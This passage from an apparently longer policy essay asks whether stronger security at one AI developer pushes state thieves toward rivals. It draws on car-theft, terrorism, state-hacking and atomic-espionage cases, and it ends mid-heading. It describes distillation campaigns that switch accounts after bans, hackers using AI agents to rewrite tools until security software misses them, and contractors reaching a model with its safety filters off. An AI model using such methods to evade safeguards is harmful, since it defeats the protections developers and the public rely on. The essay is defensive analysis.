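The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Cities with LoJack had about 18 car thefts per 1,000 people, compared with 12 in the whole sample, and theft might have fallen in some of those cities anyway. Crime was also changing quickly in those years.

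### The same tracker in Mexico

In Mexico, Ford put LoJack in selected models at no extra charge, but only in four states. Its dealers advertised this heavily, so thieves knew which models to avoid. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) uses insurers' records of thefts from 1999 to 2004 to study how thieves responded.

| Cars | Thefts per year before LoJack | Estimated change | Standard error |
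|---|---|---|---|
| LoJack models in the four states | 247 | −119 | 2 |
| The same models in other states | 42 | +22 | 5 |
| Other models in the four states | 3,873 | −298 | 236 |
| Other models in other states | 824 | +42 | 49 |

Thefts of the protected cars fell by 48 percent. About 18 percent of that reduction was offset by additional thefts of the same models in states without LoJack. Most of these additional thefts were probably close by, since theft risk for these models rose by 156 percent in the nearest third of those states and showed no statistically significant change farther away.

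Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear shift to other models, and suggests that many thieves were supplying a market for particular parts. But the estimates in the last two rows of the table are too imprecise to rule out such a shift. If the other 97 prevented thefts had all moved to other models in the four states, thefts of those models would have risen by only 2.5 percent, well within the margin of error. The 18 percent is therefore better read as the displacement the study could detect than as an upper limit on the total.

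After a year, owners had to pay about $100 to keep the tracking service, and only 60 percent did. Thieves couldn't tell who had paid, and theft risk was still 44 percent lower in the second year, after being 51 percent lower in the first. Thieves may not have known that some owners had dropped the service, but the result fits the American finding that a hidden device can deter thieves without being in every car.

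Cook and MacDonald describe another case of displacement. A 1984 US law required manufacturers to put identification numbers on the major parts of frequently stolen car models. Theft then shifted from new cars with marked parts to older, unmarked cars, by as much as 20 percent while the marked cars were new.

### Reviews of crime-prevention projects

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that aimed to make crimes harder, riskier or less rewarding. Many of these evaluations contained several tests for displacement or for diffusion of benefits, which occurs when protecting one target also lowers crime against others. The table shows how often the tests found each, as reported in *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (Guerette, 2009), a guide for American police.

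| What might change | Tests | Found displacement | Found diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Type of target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Displacement and diffusion were equally common overall only because diffusion was so common in the tests of place. In the other 300 tests, displacement appeared 28 percent of the time and diffusion 17 percent. Crime often falls in the streets around a project, perhaps because offenders don't know exactly where the extra protection ends. A state is unlikely to confuse one AI company with another in this way, though it might wonder whether two companies share a security supplier.

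When crime did move, usually only part of it did. In 13 projects with good enough data for a comparison, displacement to other places was on average smaller than the project's own reduction in crime. Guerette also cites a British community program whose evaluators looked at 383 surrounding zones and found signs of displacement in 2 percent and of diffusion in 23 percent.

These figures are a rough guide. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that the reviewers counted any evidence consistent with displacement or diffusion, although many of the original studies had weak designs. Researchers can also miss displacement because, as Guerette notes, offenders may move to places where nobody has data or to crimes that victims seldom report.

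### Terrorists and metal detectors

Terrorist groups resemble state attackers more than car thieves do, because they plan ahead and can pursue the same political aim in several ways. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) studied quarterly counts of different types of transnational attack from 1968 to 1988. Their statistical model allowed the types to influence one another over time, and they tested whether the pattern of attacks changed after each of six policies began.

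After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings and attacks on diplomats fell, but kidnappings, assassinations and hostage sieges increased. In the University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, Enders compares terrorist groups to businesses with limited resources and says they switch to a similar kind of attack when one kind requires more resources.

Because most airports installed the detectors, hijackers couldn't count on finding an unprotected one, and terrorists turned to other kinds of attack. If all the frontier developers protected their weights well, a state might turn to distillation, or pay researchers to reveal training methods. The public could still be better off, because distillation copies only part of a model's ability. But a substitute attack can also be more harmful than the original. The US National Science Foundation reports Sandler's conclusion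 that when terrorists bypassed protected buildings and attacked people instead, there may have been fewer incidents, but they did more harm to people.

A research summary from Public Safety Canada, a government department, reports that there are almost no high-quality evaluations of counterterrorism measures. The summary reports that metal detectors reduce hijackings but may push terrorists toward other kinds of attack.

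### How a state differs from a thief

According to Guerette, offenders are more likely to move to another target if they are highly motivated, know of other targets and have opportunities nearby. Casual offenders often give up. American car theft seems to fit this pattern. As locks improved, juveniles fell from 44 percent of car theft arrests in 1994 to 25 percent in 2006, a larger fall than for other property crimes. A state that has decided to get a frontier model is highly motivated and can easily identify the other developers, so displacement is probably much more likely than the 26 percent in the review.

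Changing targets still takes time, even for a state. An employee it has recruited at one company can't give it access to another, and tools built for one network may not work on the next. If the switch takes six months, by then a downloadable model may do much of what the state wanted.

A state might also look for the same model in a less secure place, as the Mexican thieves apparently did. A model's weights may be stored on a cloud company's servers, in a foreign data center and in the developer's own building. A state that wants that particular model would look for the weakest of those sites before turning to a rival's. The developer has every reason to prevent this kind of displacement, unlike displacement to a rival, because it suffers the loss wherever the theft happens.

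The LoJack results are harder to apply to AI developers because the device worked largely by getting professional thieves arrested. Hackers who work for a foreign government usually stay in their own country, where the victim's police can't reach them, so they can try again. American police also recovered 95 percent of the stolen cars that had LoJack, but a developer's monitoring has to catch the thief before the copying is finished.

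States also steal from far fewer targets than car thieves do, so hidden protection has to be common to deter them. If 3 percent of targets had a hidden trap, a state that attacked once would have only a 3 percent chance of hitting one. If two of four developers had traps and the state didn't know which, it would have a 50 percent chance of hitting a trap if it attacked one developer, and an 83 percent chance if it attacked two.

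### Visible and hidden measures at AI developers

Nobody has measured how these security measures affect attacks on rival AI developers. The table is based on the theory, adjusted for what a capable intelligence service could find out.

| Measure | What a state can see | Likely effect on rivals |
|---|---|---|
| A published security level, such as SL3 | The level the company says it meets, and which rivals say less | Diverts attacks to companies with a lower level or none |
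| A certificate from an outside auditor | That the company passed, and roughly what the auditor checked | Diverts attacks if only some companies have one |
| Fences, guards and other protection at a data center | Much of it, from the street or a satellite | Diverts physical break-ins, but does little to remote hacking |
| Monitoring of networks and access to weights | Perhaps the supplier, but not what triggers an alarm | Makes attacks on all developers riskier if the state can't tell who does it well |
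| Decoys, such as fake weight files that raise an alarm | Nothing, until somebody touches one | Makes attacks on all developers riskier and wastes the attacker's time |
| Work against insider threats | General policies, but not whom the company is watching | Makes recruiting riskier everywhere, unless one company is known to be strict |

A measure can be partly visible. People in Boston could know that LoJack existed without being able to tell which cars had it. AI developers could get a similar effect by announcing that some of them use decoys, without saying which. A state attacker would then have to be careful at every developer, including those without decoys.

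Decoys could also make stolen weights less trustworthy. If some developers leave convincing but faulty copies of their models on their networks, a thief can't be sure that any stolen file is genuine. The thief can check a copy of a released model by comparing its answers with those of the public version. An unreleased model has no public version, so the doubt would last longer for the models that a state probably wants most.

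However, hidden measures may not stay hidden from a state. The studies don't report that car thieves had informants at the company that installed the trackers, but a foreign intelligence service can recruit an engineer who knows where a developer keeps its decoys. The decoys then no longer protect anyone, and the state can use the same information to pick the company with the poorest monitoring. Developers therefore need to limit who knows about hidden measures, even among their own staff.

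The theory also suggests that a government should subsidize hidden protection, such as decoys and monitoring, which helps a company's rivals and the public without the company getting the full benefit. Companies already have good reason to buy visible protection that makes their rivals look easier to rob. Massachusetts applied similar reasoning to cars by requiring insurers to give at least a 25 percent discount to owners with both an anti-theft device and a recovery system such as LoJack. But Shavell warns that a government's power to influence precautions depends on whether it can find out what people do with what they buy. A government that subsidizes hidden security therefore needs inspectors who can check how it is used.

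### Proof of security

Regulators can't enforce a security requirement without evidence that a company meets it. The public also has a claim to that evidence, since it would bear much of the harm from a theft. But a state planning a theft could use a published list of developers and their security levels to choose the easiest target.

Keeping silent doesn't fully solve this for a weak company. Shavell gives the example of car owners who put a sticker on the window to show that they have an alarm. Each sticker makes cars without one look like easier targets. Similarly, if Anthropic and OpenAI published audited proof of strong security and a third developer published nothing, a state would infer that the third developer's security was weaker.

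Shavell adds that alarm stickers stop working if owners without alarms can get them too. Similarly, a developer's unsupported claim to be secure should neither reassure the public nor divert attackers. An independent audit makes the claim believable to both the public and the state.

Auditors could give the government a full report on each developer while the public learns only whether each one meets a minimum standard. If they all pass, the published result doesn't rank them. A company that exceeds the minimum would have to keep its extra protection secret, which would make that protection less likely to divert an attack to another developer and more likely to stop or deter one.

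If a company fails, naming it at once would point attackers to it, but keeping the result secret would remove much of the pressure to improve. The regulator could give the company a short deadline and publish the failure afterwards, much as security researchers often give a software company time to fix a flaw before describing it in public. Until the deadline, the regulator could also restrict the company's most dangerous models, so that a state has less to gain from learning of the failure.

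Full secrecy would probably hide less from a state than from everybody else. An intelligence service can probe networks, recruit employees and buy information from contractors, while customers and legislators have to rely on what companies and auditors tell them. It therefore makes sense to publish whether a company meets a basic standard, and to keep secret the details that would help an intruder, such as the location of decoys and the gaps in monitoring. The regulator would also need excellent security, because a state that obtained its audit reports on every frontier developer would learn which one to steal from and how.

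## Observed behavior of state hacking groups

Government hackers have been breaking into companies for more than twenty years. If better security at one organization drives them to another, the known cases should include some examples. In a clear example, a group would want something from one organization, give up because of its defenses, and then take an equivalent from another.

In many well-known cases, including several breaches of US defense subcontractors, hackers used a supplier's network to reach the organization they originally wanted to steal from. These cases are not displacement among rivals.

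### Suppliers as a way in

In March 2011, the American security company RSA announced that intruders had stolen information about SecurID, its system of small devices that generate login codes. In May, attackers used that information against Lockheed Martin, a defense contractor that used SecurID. Lockheed said it stopped them before they got any customer, program or employee data. The head of the NSA later blamed China for the theft from RSA.

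The attackers may have breached RSA because Lockheed's own defenses were too strong, but RSA's many valuable customers would have made it an attractive target even if Lockheed had been easy to breach. Another defense contractor, L-3 Communications, had warned its staff in April about attackers using SecurID information. If the same group was responsible, it was already targeting several contractors at once, and there is no public sign that its failure at Lockheed led it to new targets.

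According to a 2018 US indictment of two of its members, the Chinese group APT10 worked with the Ministry of State Security. From about 2006 it broke into more than 45 technology companies and government agencies. From about 2014 it also broke into managed service providers, which run other companies' computer systems, and through them reached clients in at least 12 countries.

APT10's shift to attacking service providers could have been a response to better security at the companies it wanted to steal from. Efficiency explains the shift just as well, since one break-in at a provider could give access to many clients' networks. Reuters later named eight of the providers, including competitors IBM, Fujitsu and Tata Consultancy Services. Each provider had different clients, so APT10 couldn't get everything it wanted from the one with the weakest security.

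In the SolarWinds operation, all 18,000 organizations that installed the altered update had the same backdoor, so the Russian group could get a first foothold in any of them about equally easily. Yet it chose to exploit very few. The White House counted nine federal agencies, including the Treasury and Commerce departments, and about 100 companies, or roughly 0.6 percent of the total. Even Nevo's higher figure of more than 200 is only about 1 percent. Ease of entry can't explain that choice, so the group must have picked most of its victims for what they had.

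The group also used routes other than SolarWinds. In January 2021, the acting head of CISA said that about 30 percent of the known victims had no direct connection to SolarWinds. It seems likely that the group had a list of organizations it wanted and used whatever route worked for each. Some of the 30 percent may instead have been easier substitutes for organizations the group couldn't enter, but no public evidence suggests this.

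### From banks to cryptocurrency

The behavior of North Korean hackers looks more like displacement. In February 2016, they tried to steal nearly $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank and succeeded in taking $81 million. They did this by sending false payment orders over SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. SWIFT then introduced mandatory security rules for its members, and in 2017 North Korean hackers began robbing South Korean cryptocurrency exchanges. They have since stolen far more from cryptocurrency companies than they ever did from banks, including about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025.

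The weakest-link argument may explain why the thieves moved from banks to cryptocurrency exchanges, since banks had improved their security and exchanges were softer targets with the same thing to steal. The price of Bitcoin also rose from about $1,000 to nearly $20,000 during 2017, which would have made exchanges more attractive even if banks had done nothing. Cryptocurrency is also easier to keep after a theft, because nobody can simply cancel a Bitcoin transfer the way banks blocked most of the Bangladesh payments.

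The hackers were slow to abandon banks. They robbed banks in India and Chile in 2018, and US agencies warned in August 2020 that the hackers had resumed robbing banks that year. Better bank security probably contributed to their shift away from banks, but the record doesn't show how much of the shift was due to security and how much to the growing rewards elsewhere.

North Korea kept stealing money after every success, even though money from one target is interchangeable with money from another, because a second million dollars is worth about as much as the first. A second AI model of the same quality is worth much less to a state that only wants to run one. North Korea's record is therefore good evidence that state hackers will change targets, but poor evidence about whether a state with one stolen model would leave the other developers alone.

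### Drone makers attacked side by side

Companies with technology similar to one another's are a better comparison for AI developers than banks or ministries. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage operation that used Claude, and links it to Midnight Blizzard, the group behind the SolarWinds hack. The operation targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The hackers copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components, targeted a maker of military drones, and stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system.

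The group also broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, to reach officials and people from drone manufacturers who stayed there. So the same group used suppliers as a way in and also attacked several similar companies directly. It didn't stop after stealing from one drone company, perhaps because each had different designs.

When security software recognized the group's tools, the group's AI agents rewrote them until they went undetected. Rebuilding tools used to be slow and expensive, which gave hackers a reason to look for an easier victim after being caught. If AI makes rebuilding easy, better detection at one company may drive fewer hackers away. But AI also makes it easier to change targets, because it helps hackers understand an unfamiliar network quickly. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

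Criminals in the same collection of cases chose their victims differently. One operator connected to the ShinyHunters group searched 1.8 million Android apps for login details that their makers had left in the code. An attacker who works this way has no particular victim in mind and will usually pass over a company that protects its login details. Displacement of this kind is probably common, but it is weak evidence of how a state that wants a frontier model would behave.

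### What incident records leave out

Several public databases cover more than the famous cases. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, keeps a list of state-sponsored cyber operations since 2005, and political scientists have built a dataset of cyber incidents between rival countries. Verizon's yearly breach report is much larger, though most of its cases are crimes. The 2025 edition covered 12,195 confirmed breaches, and 30 percent involved a third party such as a supplier, up from 15 percent a year earlier. That fits the many accounts of hackers entering through suppliers, but it doesn't show whether they moved from one company to its rivals.

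All of these records leave out intrusions that nobody detected. Suppose a group breaks into 40 weakly protected companies and ten strong ones. If the weak companies detect a fifth of the intrusions and the strong ones detect four fifths, both sets of companies will report eight. Somebody who studied only the reports might conclude that the hackers didn't consider security when choosing targets. A company that improves its monitoring may even report more intrusions just as hackers begin to avoid it.

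Much of the data comes from security companies, which mainly see their own customers' networks. If a hacking group gives up on one of those customers and steals from a company without a security vendor instead, the data won't show that the group changed targets.

The records also rarely include organizations that hackers considered and passed over. If a group examines five companies and breaches one, the database will usually contain only that breach, with no information about why the other four escaped. Researchers can count the houses on a street that burglars left alone, but they can't easily list the organizations that an intelligence service passed over, because its choice of targets depends on secret instructions.

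AI companies may be able to fill part of this gap. Because the Russian group planned its operations with Claude, Anthropic could see some organizations the group was still considering. Such records could show which targets hackers drop and what they do next. But Anthropic sees only the hackers who use its models, and it published the cases from December 2025 to August 2026 that it found most notable, so they aren't a representative sample.

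### Distillation from several developers at once

The best public record of attackers choosing among AI developers comes from distillation. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026) names the models that six Chinese companies used. DeepSeek and Moonshot took answers from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Alibaba and StepFun used Claude and GPT, and MiniMax used Claude and Gemini. CyberInsider reports that Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026.

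According to the agencies, the Chinese companies used several developers' models to get the best features of each and to prevent any single provider from seeing the whole campaign. The second reason is especially hard to reconcile with the weakest-link argument, since it means that an attacker may target several developers to stay hidden from each.

The advisory is less helpful on timing. It dates DeepSeek's campaign to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were released in August and September 2025. It gives no monthly figures that would show whether attackers moved from one developer to another. The agencies could list only activity that someone had detected, so Grok's absence from most of the lists may partly reflect how closely xAI was watching.

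Other evidence does suggest that the campaigns overlapped. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that they had been victims of distillation attacks, according to Lawfare. Anthropic had counted 16 million exchanges by then. The volumes it reported in September were much larger:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Rough daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
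| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic had strengthened its detection earlier in the year, but the attackers remained active. Some of the increase may come from better counting. Still, when Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second set of accounts and kept querying Claude. The advisory also describes systems that automatically switched to another route when a provider blocked one.

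Shared resellers make it easy to attack several developers, because a company with a reseller network can add another developer with little extra work. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller that offered access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently to collect customers' exchanges with both. Stealing weights is different, because a state would have to break into each developer's internal systems separately.

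Distillation is also imperfect evidence of how governments would behave. Even if the Chinese government knew about the campaigns, companies ran them for commercial reasons. An intelligence service might have different priorities, and it would care more about the consequences of being caught.

### Z.ai's switch to weaker safeguards

One of these companies did change targets because of a developer's defenses. Before releasing its GLM-5.3 model, Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking abilities. Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, which were stronger than those on Anthropic's other public models, made its answers less useful to Z.ai. Anthropic says it saw Z.ai employees give up and switch to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's best model, expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

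This is the clearest public case of displacement between frontier developers. Anthropic saw both the switch and the employees' reason for it, which most incident records lack. However, only Anthropic has described the episode, and it has an interest in showing that its safeguards work better than a rival's.

Only part of the attack moved to the rival developer. Z.ai used the rival's model to solve hacking problems and Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions, so some of the work moved from Anthropic's strongest model to one of its older models. When a developer protects its newest model much better than its older ones, those older models may therefore be the weakest link.

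The public may have gained little from Fable's safeguards in this case, because Z.ai still published a model with hacking abilities close to those of Claude Mythos Preview. The model might have been considerably more capable if Z.ai had been able to learn from Fable. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the model's ability came from distillation.

Changing targets was also unusually easy for Z.ai, which could test a safeguard by sending questions, see at once whether the answers were useful, and try another model the same day. A state trying to steal weights might spend months getting into a network before learning how good the network's defenses were. By then it would have recruited people and built tools for that particular developer, which is a reason to keep trying.

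Keeping a model from the public seems to have been a stronger barrier. Anthropic says it observed no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. Restricting access protects against attackers who need an ordinary account, but a state with a spy inside the company wouldn't need one.

### Contractors and false job applicants

Some people outside Anthropic used Mythos Preview without permission. In April 2026, an outside tip led the company to discover that a few contractors at firms that label its data had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), they used several models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biological answers.

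Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors took no weights or customer data and didn't get into the company's core networks. They gained access through a supplier, and there is no sign that they worked for a government or had tried another developer first.

A state could have used a similar opening. About 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where the company had left its biological filters off for eleven months. The same error stopped the system from recording the traffic it was supposed to flag. Outside firms vetted the people with access, and Anthropic acknowledged that before April a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of these firms. Anthropic later searched the old transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, but a developer that learns about an intrusion from an outsider's tip can't be confident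 that it knows about every other intrusion.

Early in 2023, a hacker copied details about OpenAI's technology from an internal discussion forum but didn't reach the systems where the company builds its models, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). No public evidence links the hacker to a government.

More recent attempts have involved people and offices. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) lists a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room among the incidents that have made Silicon Valley worry about foreign spies. Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more to do so. It also warned that state-backed groups might pressure its employees.

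These incidents show that more than one developer is a target, but not that the same government is behind them. They also happened while several companies were improving their security at the same time. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put turnstiles in its offices, Anthropic has recruited intelligence staff to watch for risks among its employees, and Meta keeps its main AI team in a building that other staff can't enter. If all of them become harder to steal from at once, outsiders will have trouble seeing whether one company's improvements lead spies to target another instead.

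### A state that can afford every developer

A state may not yet have much reason to choose between frontier developers. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites a December 4 Financial Times report that security reviews put both companies at or just below SL3, too low to reliably stop government hackers. If that is right, a leading state could try both with a reasonable chance of success, so the absence of visible displacement between them is almost no evidence of what would happen if one reached SL4.

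The record suggests that in ordinary operations, a rich state would attack several developers. The Russian and Chinese groups attacked many organizations in parallel, including some in the same business. In the earlier example with three AI developers, A would then lower the overall risk from 0.94 to 0.865 by cutting its own risk to 0.1.

But even a state that never drops a target can shift effort between targets. Suppose that after A's improvement the state still attacks all three developers but moves its best people from A to C, which raises the chance of success at C from 0.7 to 0.8. The chance that every attack fails is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.09, so the overall risk is 0.91. This shift removes more than half of the public benefit of A's improvement, although a list of victims would still contain the same three companies.

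No public dataset measures how much effort a state puts into each target. Outsiders are least likely to discover OC5 operations, for which even a leading state might have to pick one developer. Dated records of failed attempts from several developers could show whether attempts against one increase after another improves its security. The developer that improved its security, looking only at its own records, would see attacks decline and might reasonably think that the state had given up.

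## Soviet espionage against the Manhattan Project and its allies

Records of modern hacking seldom show how a state chose its targets. Historians know more about how the Soviet Union got the secrets of the atomic bomb, because some Soviet files became available after the country collapsed. Between 1993 and 1996, the journalist Alexander Vassiliev took notes on wartime reports of the KGB, which had other names at the time. His *Yellow Notebook No.1* covers the people the KGB recruited, some who refused, and Moscow's complaints to its officers abroad. The GRU, Soviet military intelligence, ran its own atomic spies, and its files are still mostly closed.

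The United States, Britain and Canada shared the secret of the atomic bomb. In September 1941, Britain became the first country to decide to build one, but it couldn't spare the steel or skilled workers during the war, according to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. Under the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, it pooled its work with the Manhattan Project, the much larger American program. British scientists moved to American laboratories or worked with Canadians in Montreal. The Americans relied on Britain to vet the British scientists.

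If the weakest-link rule had applied to the United States, Britain and Canada, Soviet spies could have taken everything they needed from the least careful of the three, however well the other two guarded the secret.

### Spies whom Britain had cleared

A KGB memorandum quoted by the journalist Ian Burrell credits John Cairncross with supplying the first atomic intelligence, at the end of 1941. Cairncross was secretary to Lord Hankey, who chaired the committee supervising the British program. He had been a Soviet spy since the mid-1930s, according to the historian John Earl Haynes in the Nuclear Museum's *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (2017). He also gave Moscow the names of American scientists who had come to London, and the KGB's New York station then tried to recruit them. Cairncross later admitted spying, but said he had only helped the Soviets fight Hitler.

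By August 1943, the KGB's main source on both the British and American programs was Engelbert Broda, an Austrian chemist at the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge. The Americans sent reports to the laboratory under an exchange agreement, and Broda passed them to the KGB. In 1944 he supplied an American reactor design that he thought contained everything needed to build a plant. When a colleague lent him the key to the library of secret reports, the KGB had the key copied.

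British security officers had suspected Broda for years. *The Viennese Connection* (Brown, 2009) quotes a May 1943 warning from MI5, the British security service, of a "definite risk" that the Communists would get any information he had. Officials decided never to send him overseas, but they left him in Cambridge, where scientists discussed all parts of the work freely.

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who had fled the Nazis, did far more damage. The British knew by 1941 that Gestapo reports described him as a Communist. According to *'What did you do to them Klaus?'* (Kassimeris and Price, 2023), MI5 had doubts about him, but the physicist Rudolf Peierls wanted him for the bomb project and vouched for him. Britain cleared many scientists with similar politics because winning the war came first. Fuchs offered his services to the Soviets in 1941 or 1942 (the sources disagree), so he was already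 a spy when he joined the British mission to the United States in late 1943.

The Americans didn't investigate Fuchs. According to the FBI's file on the case, the British had assured General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, that they had cleared every member of their mission. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report to Congress, explains that the Army didn't ask what evidence lay behind such assurances because Britain was a sovereign country. During the war, nobody could make inquiries in Germany, where Fuchs had spent most of his life. In 1944, an MI5 officer advised against telling the Americans about Fuchs's politics.

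Alan Nunn May, a British physicist and secret Communist, worked at the Montreal laboratory and visited an American laboratory near Chicago four times in 1944. Groves became worried about how much he was learning there. James Chadwick, the senior British scientist, questioned Nunn May in January 1945 and reported that he was "exceptionally reliable and close-mouthed". Around the same time, the GRU ordered its officers in Canada to contact him.

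### Spies inside the American program

Theodore Hall was a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb. In October 1944, while on leave in New York, he looked for someone who could put him in touch with the Soviets. He tried a film distributor, whose director sent him to a journalist at a Russian-language newspaper. A friend then took a copy of Hall's report to the Soviet consulate.

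The KGB had to recruit David Greenglass, an Army machinist. By chance, the Army had sent him to Los Alamos, where he made molds for the explosive lenses that set off the plutonium bomb. His brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, already ran a Soviet spy network. Rosenberg and his wife recruited Greenglass's wife, who persuaded her husband to help.

George Koval, an American with an engineering degree from Moscow, was already a GRU spy when the Army drafted him. He kept quiet about the degree and did well on technical tests, and the Army assigned him to the Manhattan Project. In 2019, historians identified another spy, Oscar Seborer (The Moscow Times, *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*, 2019). Of the four known Soviet spies at Los Alamos, only Fuchs came with a British clearance.

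American vetting had missed some obvious warnings. Hall and Greenglass had both belonged to the Young Communist League. The Joint Committee blames these lapses on the rush to hire tens of thousands of people and the effort spent keeping out German, Italian and Japanese agents. The Army also kept the FBI out of vetting.

But American security did catch some people. After the FBI saw the chemist Clarence Hiskey meeting a GRU officer, the Army called him up for military service and posted him to rural Canada. The project also removed the physicist Joseph Weinberg after the FBI overheard him offering to help the Soviet Union.

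### What each spy gave

| Spy | Cleared by | When he helped | What he gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cairncross | Britain | From late 1941 | Secret British papers and the names of visiting American scientists |
| Broda | Britain | From late 1942 | British reactor research and American reports held in Cambridge |
| Fuchs | Britain, and the US accepted it | From 1941 or 1942, with American secrets from February 1944 | Uranium enrichment by gaseous diffusion, and detailed data on the bombs |
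| Nunn May | Britain | 1945 | A general report on atomic research and tiny samples of uranium |
| Hall | United States | From October 1944 | A report on Los Alamos, its leading scientists and the workings of the bomb |
| Greenglass | United States | From the winter of 1944–45 | Sketches of the lens molds and of the plutonium bomb |
| Koval | United States | Until 1946 | Unclear, though he worked on radiation safety at Oak Ridge and in Ohio |

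Fuchs gave the most useful technical information. The Americans had built three kinds of plant for enriching uranium before learning that gaseous diffusion worked best, and Fuchs described that method to the Soviets. At Los Alamos, he could supply calculations that were beyond Greenglass. But the KGB lost touch with him when he moved there in August 1944 and didn't meet him again until February 1945. As far as KGB files show, Hall gave the agency information from inside Los Alamos several months before Fuchs did.

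Historians disagree about how much Nunn May gave away. The head of the Montreal laboratory thought Nunn May had no official knowledge of how the big American plutonium reactors worked, though he probably had a fair idea. *Alan Nunn May*, on historyofrights.ca, argues that the Canadian spy ring was never likely to reveal bomb research. The Joint Committee thought it prudent to assume that Nunn May had told the Soviets nearly everything important he knew.

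### How much time the Soviets saved

In 1949, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, 49 months after the first American test. The Joint Committee estimated that Fuchs, Nunn May, Greenglass and Bruno Pontecorvo had together saved the Soviets at least 18 months. Pontecorvo, a physicist who had worked in Montreal, fled to the Soviet Union in 1950, and the committee didn't know whether he had spied before that. Its report leaves out Hall, Koval and Broda, so it gives too much credit to the four it names.

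The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates that espionage saved the Soviet bomb program about two years. The historian David Holloway says it saved months or even years, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). A science writer for the New York Times guessed that Fuchs alone saved the Soviets between three and ten years, but the upper end seems implausible for a country that already had many good physicists.

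Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* reports that an American forecast from 1946 gave the Soviets about five years to build a bomb, or until 1951. That fits a saving of about two years from espionage, but it is weak support because the forecasters could easily have misjudged how fast the Soviets would work without help.

Haynes thinks the Soviets mainly learned which engineering methods worked, so they could skip the Americans' failures and build a bomb at a fraction of the cost. But they were slow to use the stolen material. In August 1943 Pavel Fitin, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, complained that the Soviet laboratory set up to exploit it was still getting organized.

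Even an 18-month speedup of the Soviet bomb could have mattered a great deal to people outside the three governments. Haynes says Stalin gave the bomb as one of three reasons for letting North Korea invade the South in 1950. By the committee's estimate, the Soviets would not have tested a bomb before early 1951 without espionage.

### Did Moscow choose the weakest partner?

According to a KGB plan from November 1944, most of the KGB's information about the American program was coming from its station in England. Haynes calls 1941 to 1943 "barren years" for the KGB in the United States.

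But Moscow kept trying to penetrate the American project. In August 1943, it made the bomb the main priority for its technical spies in both countries. In February 1944, its officers proposed placing agents near Los Alamos and the Oak Ridge plant in Tennessee. The KGB pursued Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, for years without success. In February 1945, when it already had Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass, it was still offering an engineer in New York extra pay to move to Oak Ridge.

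The KGB did better in Britain partly because it had started earlier. It already had Cairncross in place, and the British program began more than a year before the American one. Stalin had also ruined the KGB's American operation by recalling and shooting most of its senior officers. By early 1941, only one experienced officer was left. The KGB's poorer results in America were therefore partly due to its own weakness rather than to strong American security.

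The presence of sympathizers explains more of the pattern than differences in security do. Fuchs and Hall volunteered, and Broda wrote his first report without being asked, but the Soviets also sought out Nunn May and Greenglass. The Joint Committee estimated that only a few hundred of the roughly 200,000 people in the three countries' programs knew enough to give sweeping help. The Soviets needed people in that group who were also willing to spy, and they took them wherever they could find them.

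Security still affected what a willing spy could deliver. Groves tried to give people only the information they needed for their own work, and in April 1944 Fuchs complained to the KGB that the Americans were withholding things from him. The Cambridge laboratory had no such rule, so Broda could learn about much more than his own research.

If British vetting had excluded Fuchs, the Soviets would have lost their best source but still had Hall and Greenglass. If the Americans had caught those two, Fuchs could still have described the bomb. The alliance's secrecy was closer to a weaker-link good than a strict weakest-link one, because each partner's security limited some of what the Soviets learned.

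### Why one source wasn't enough

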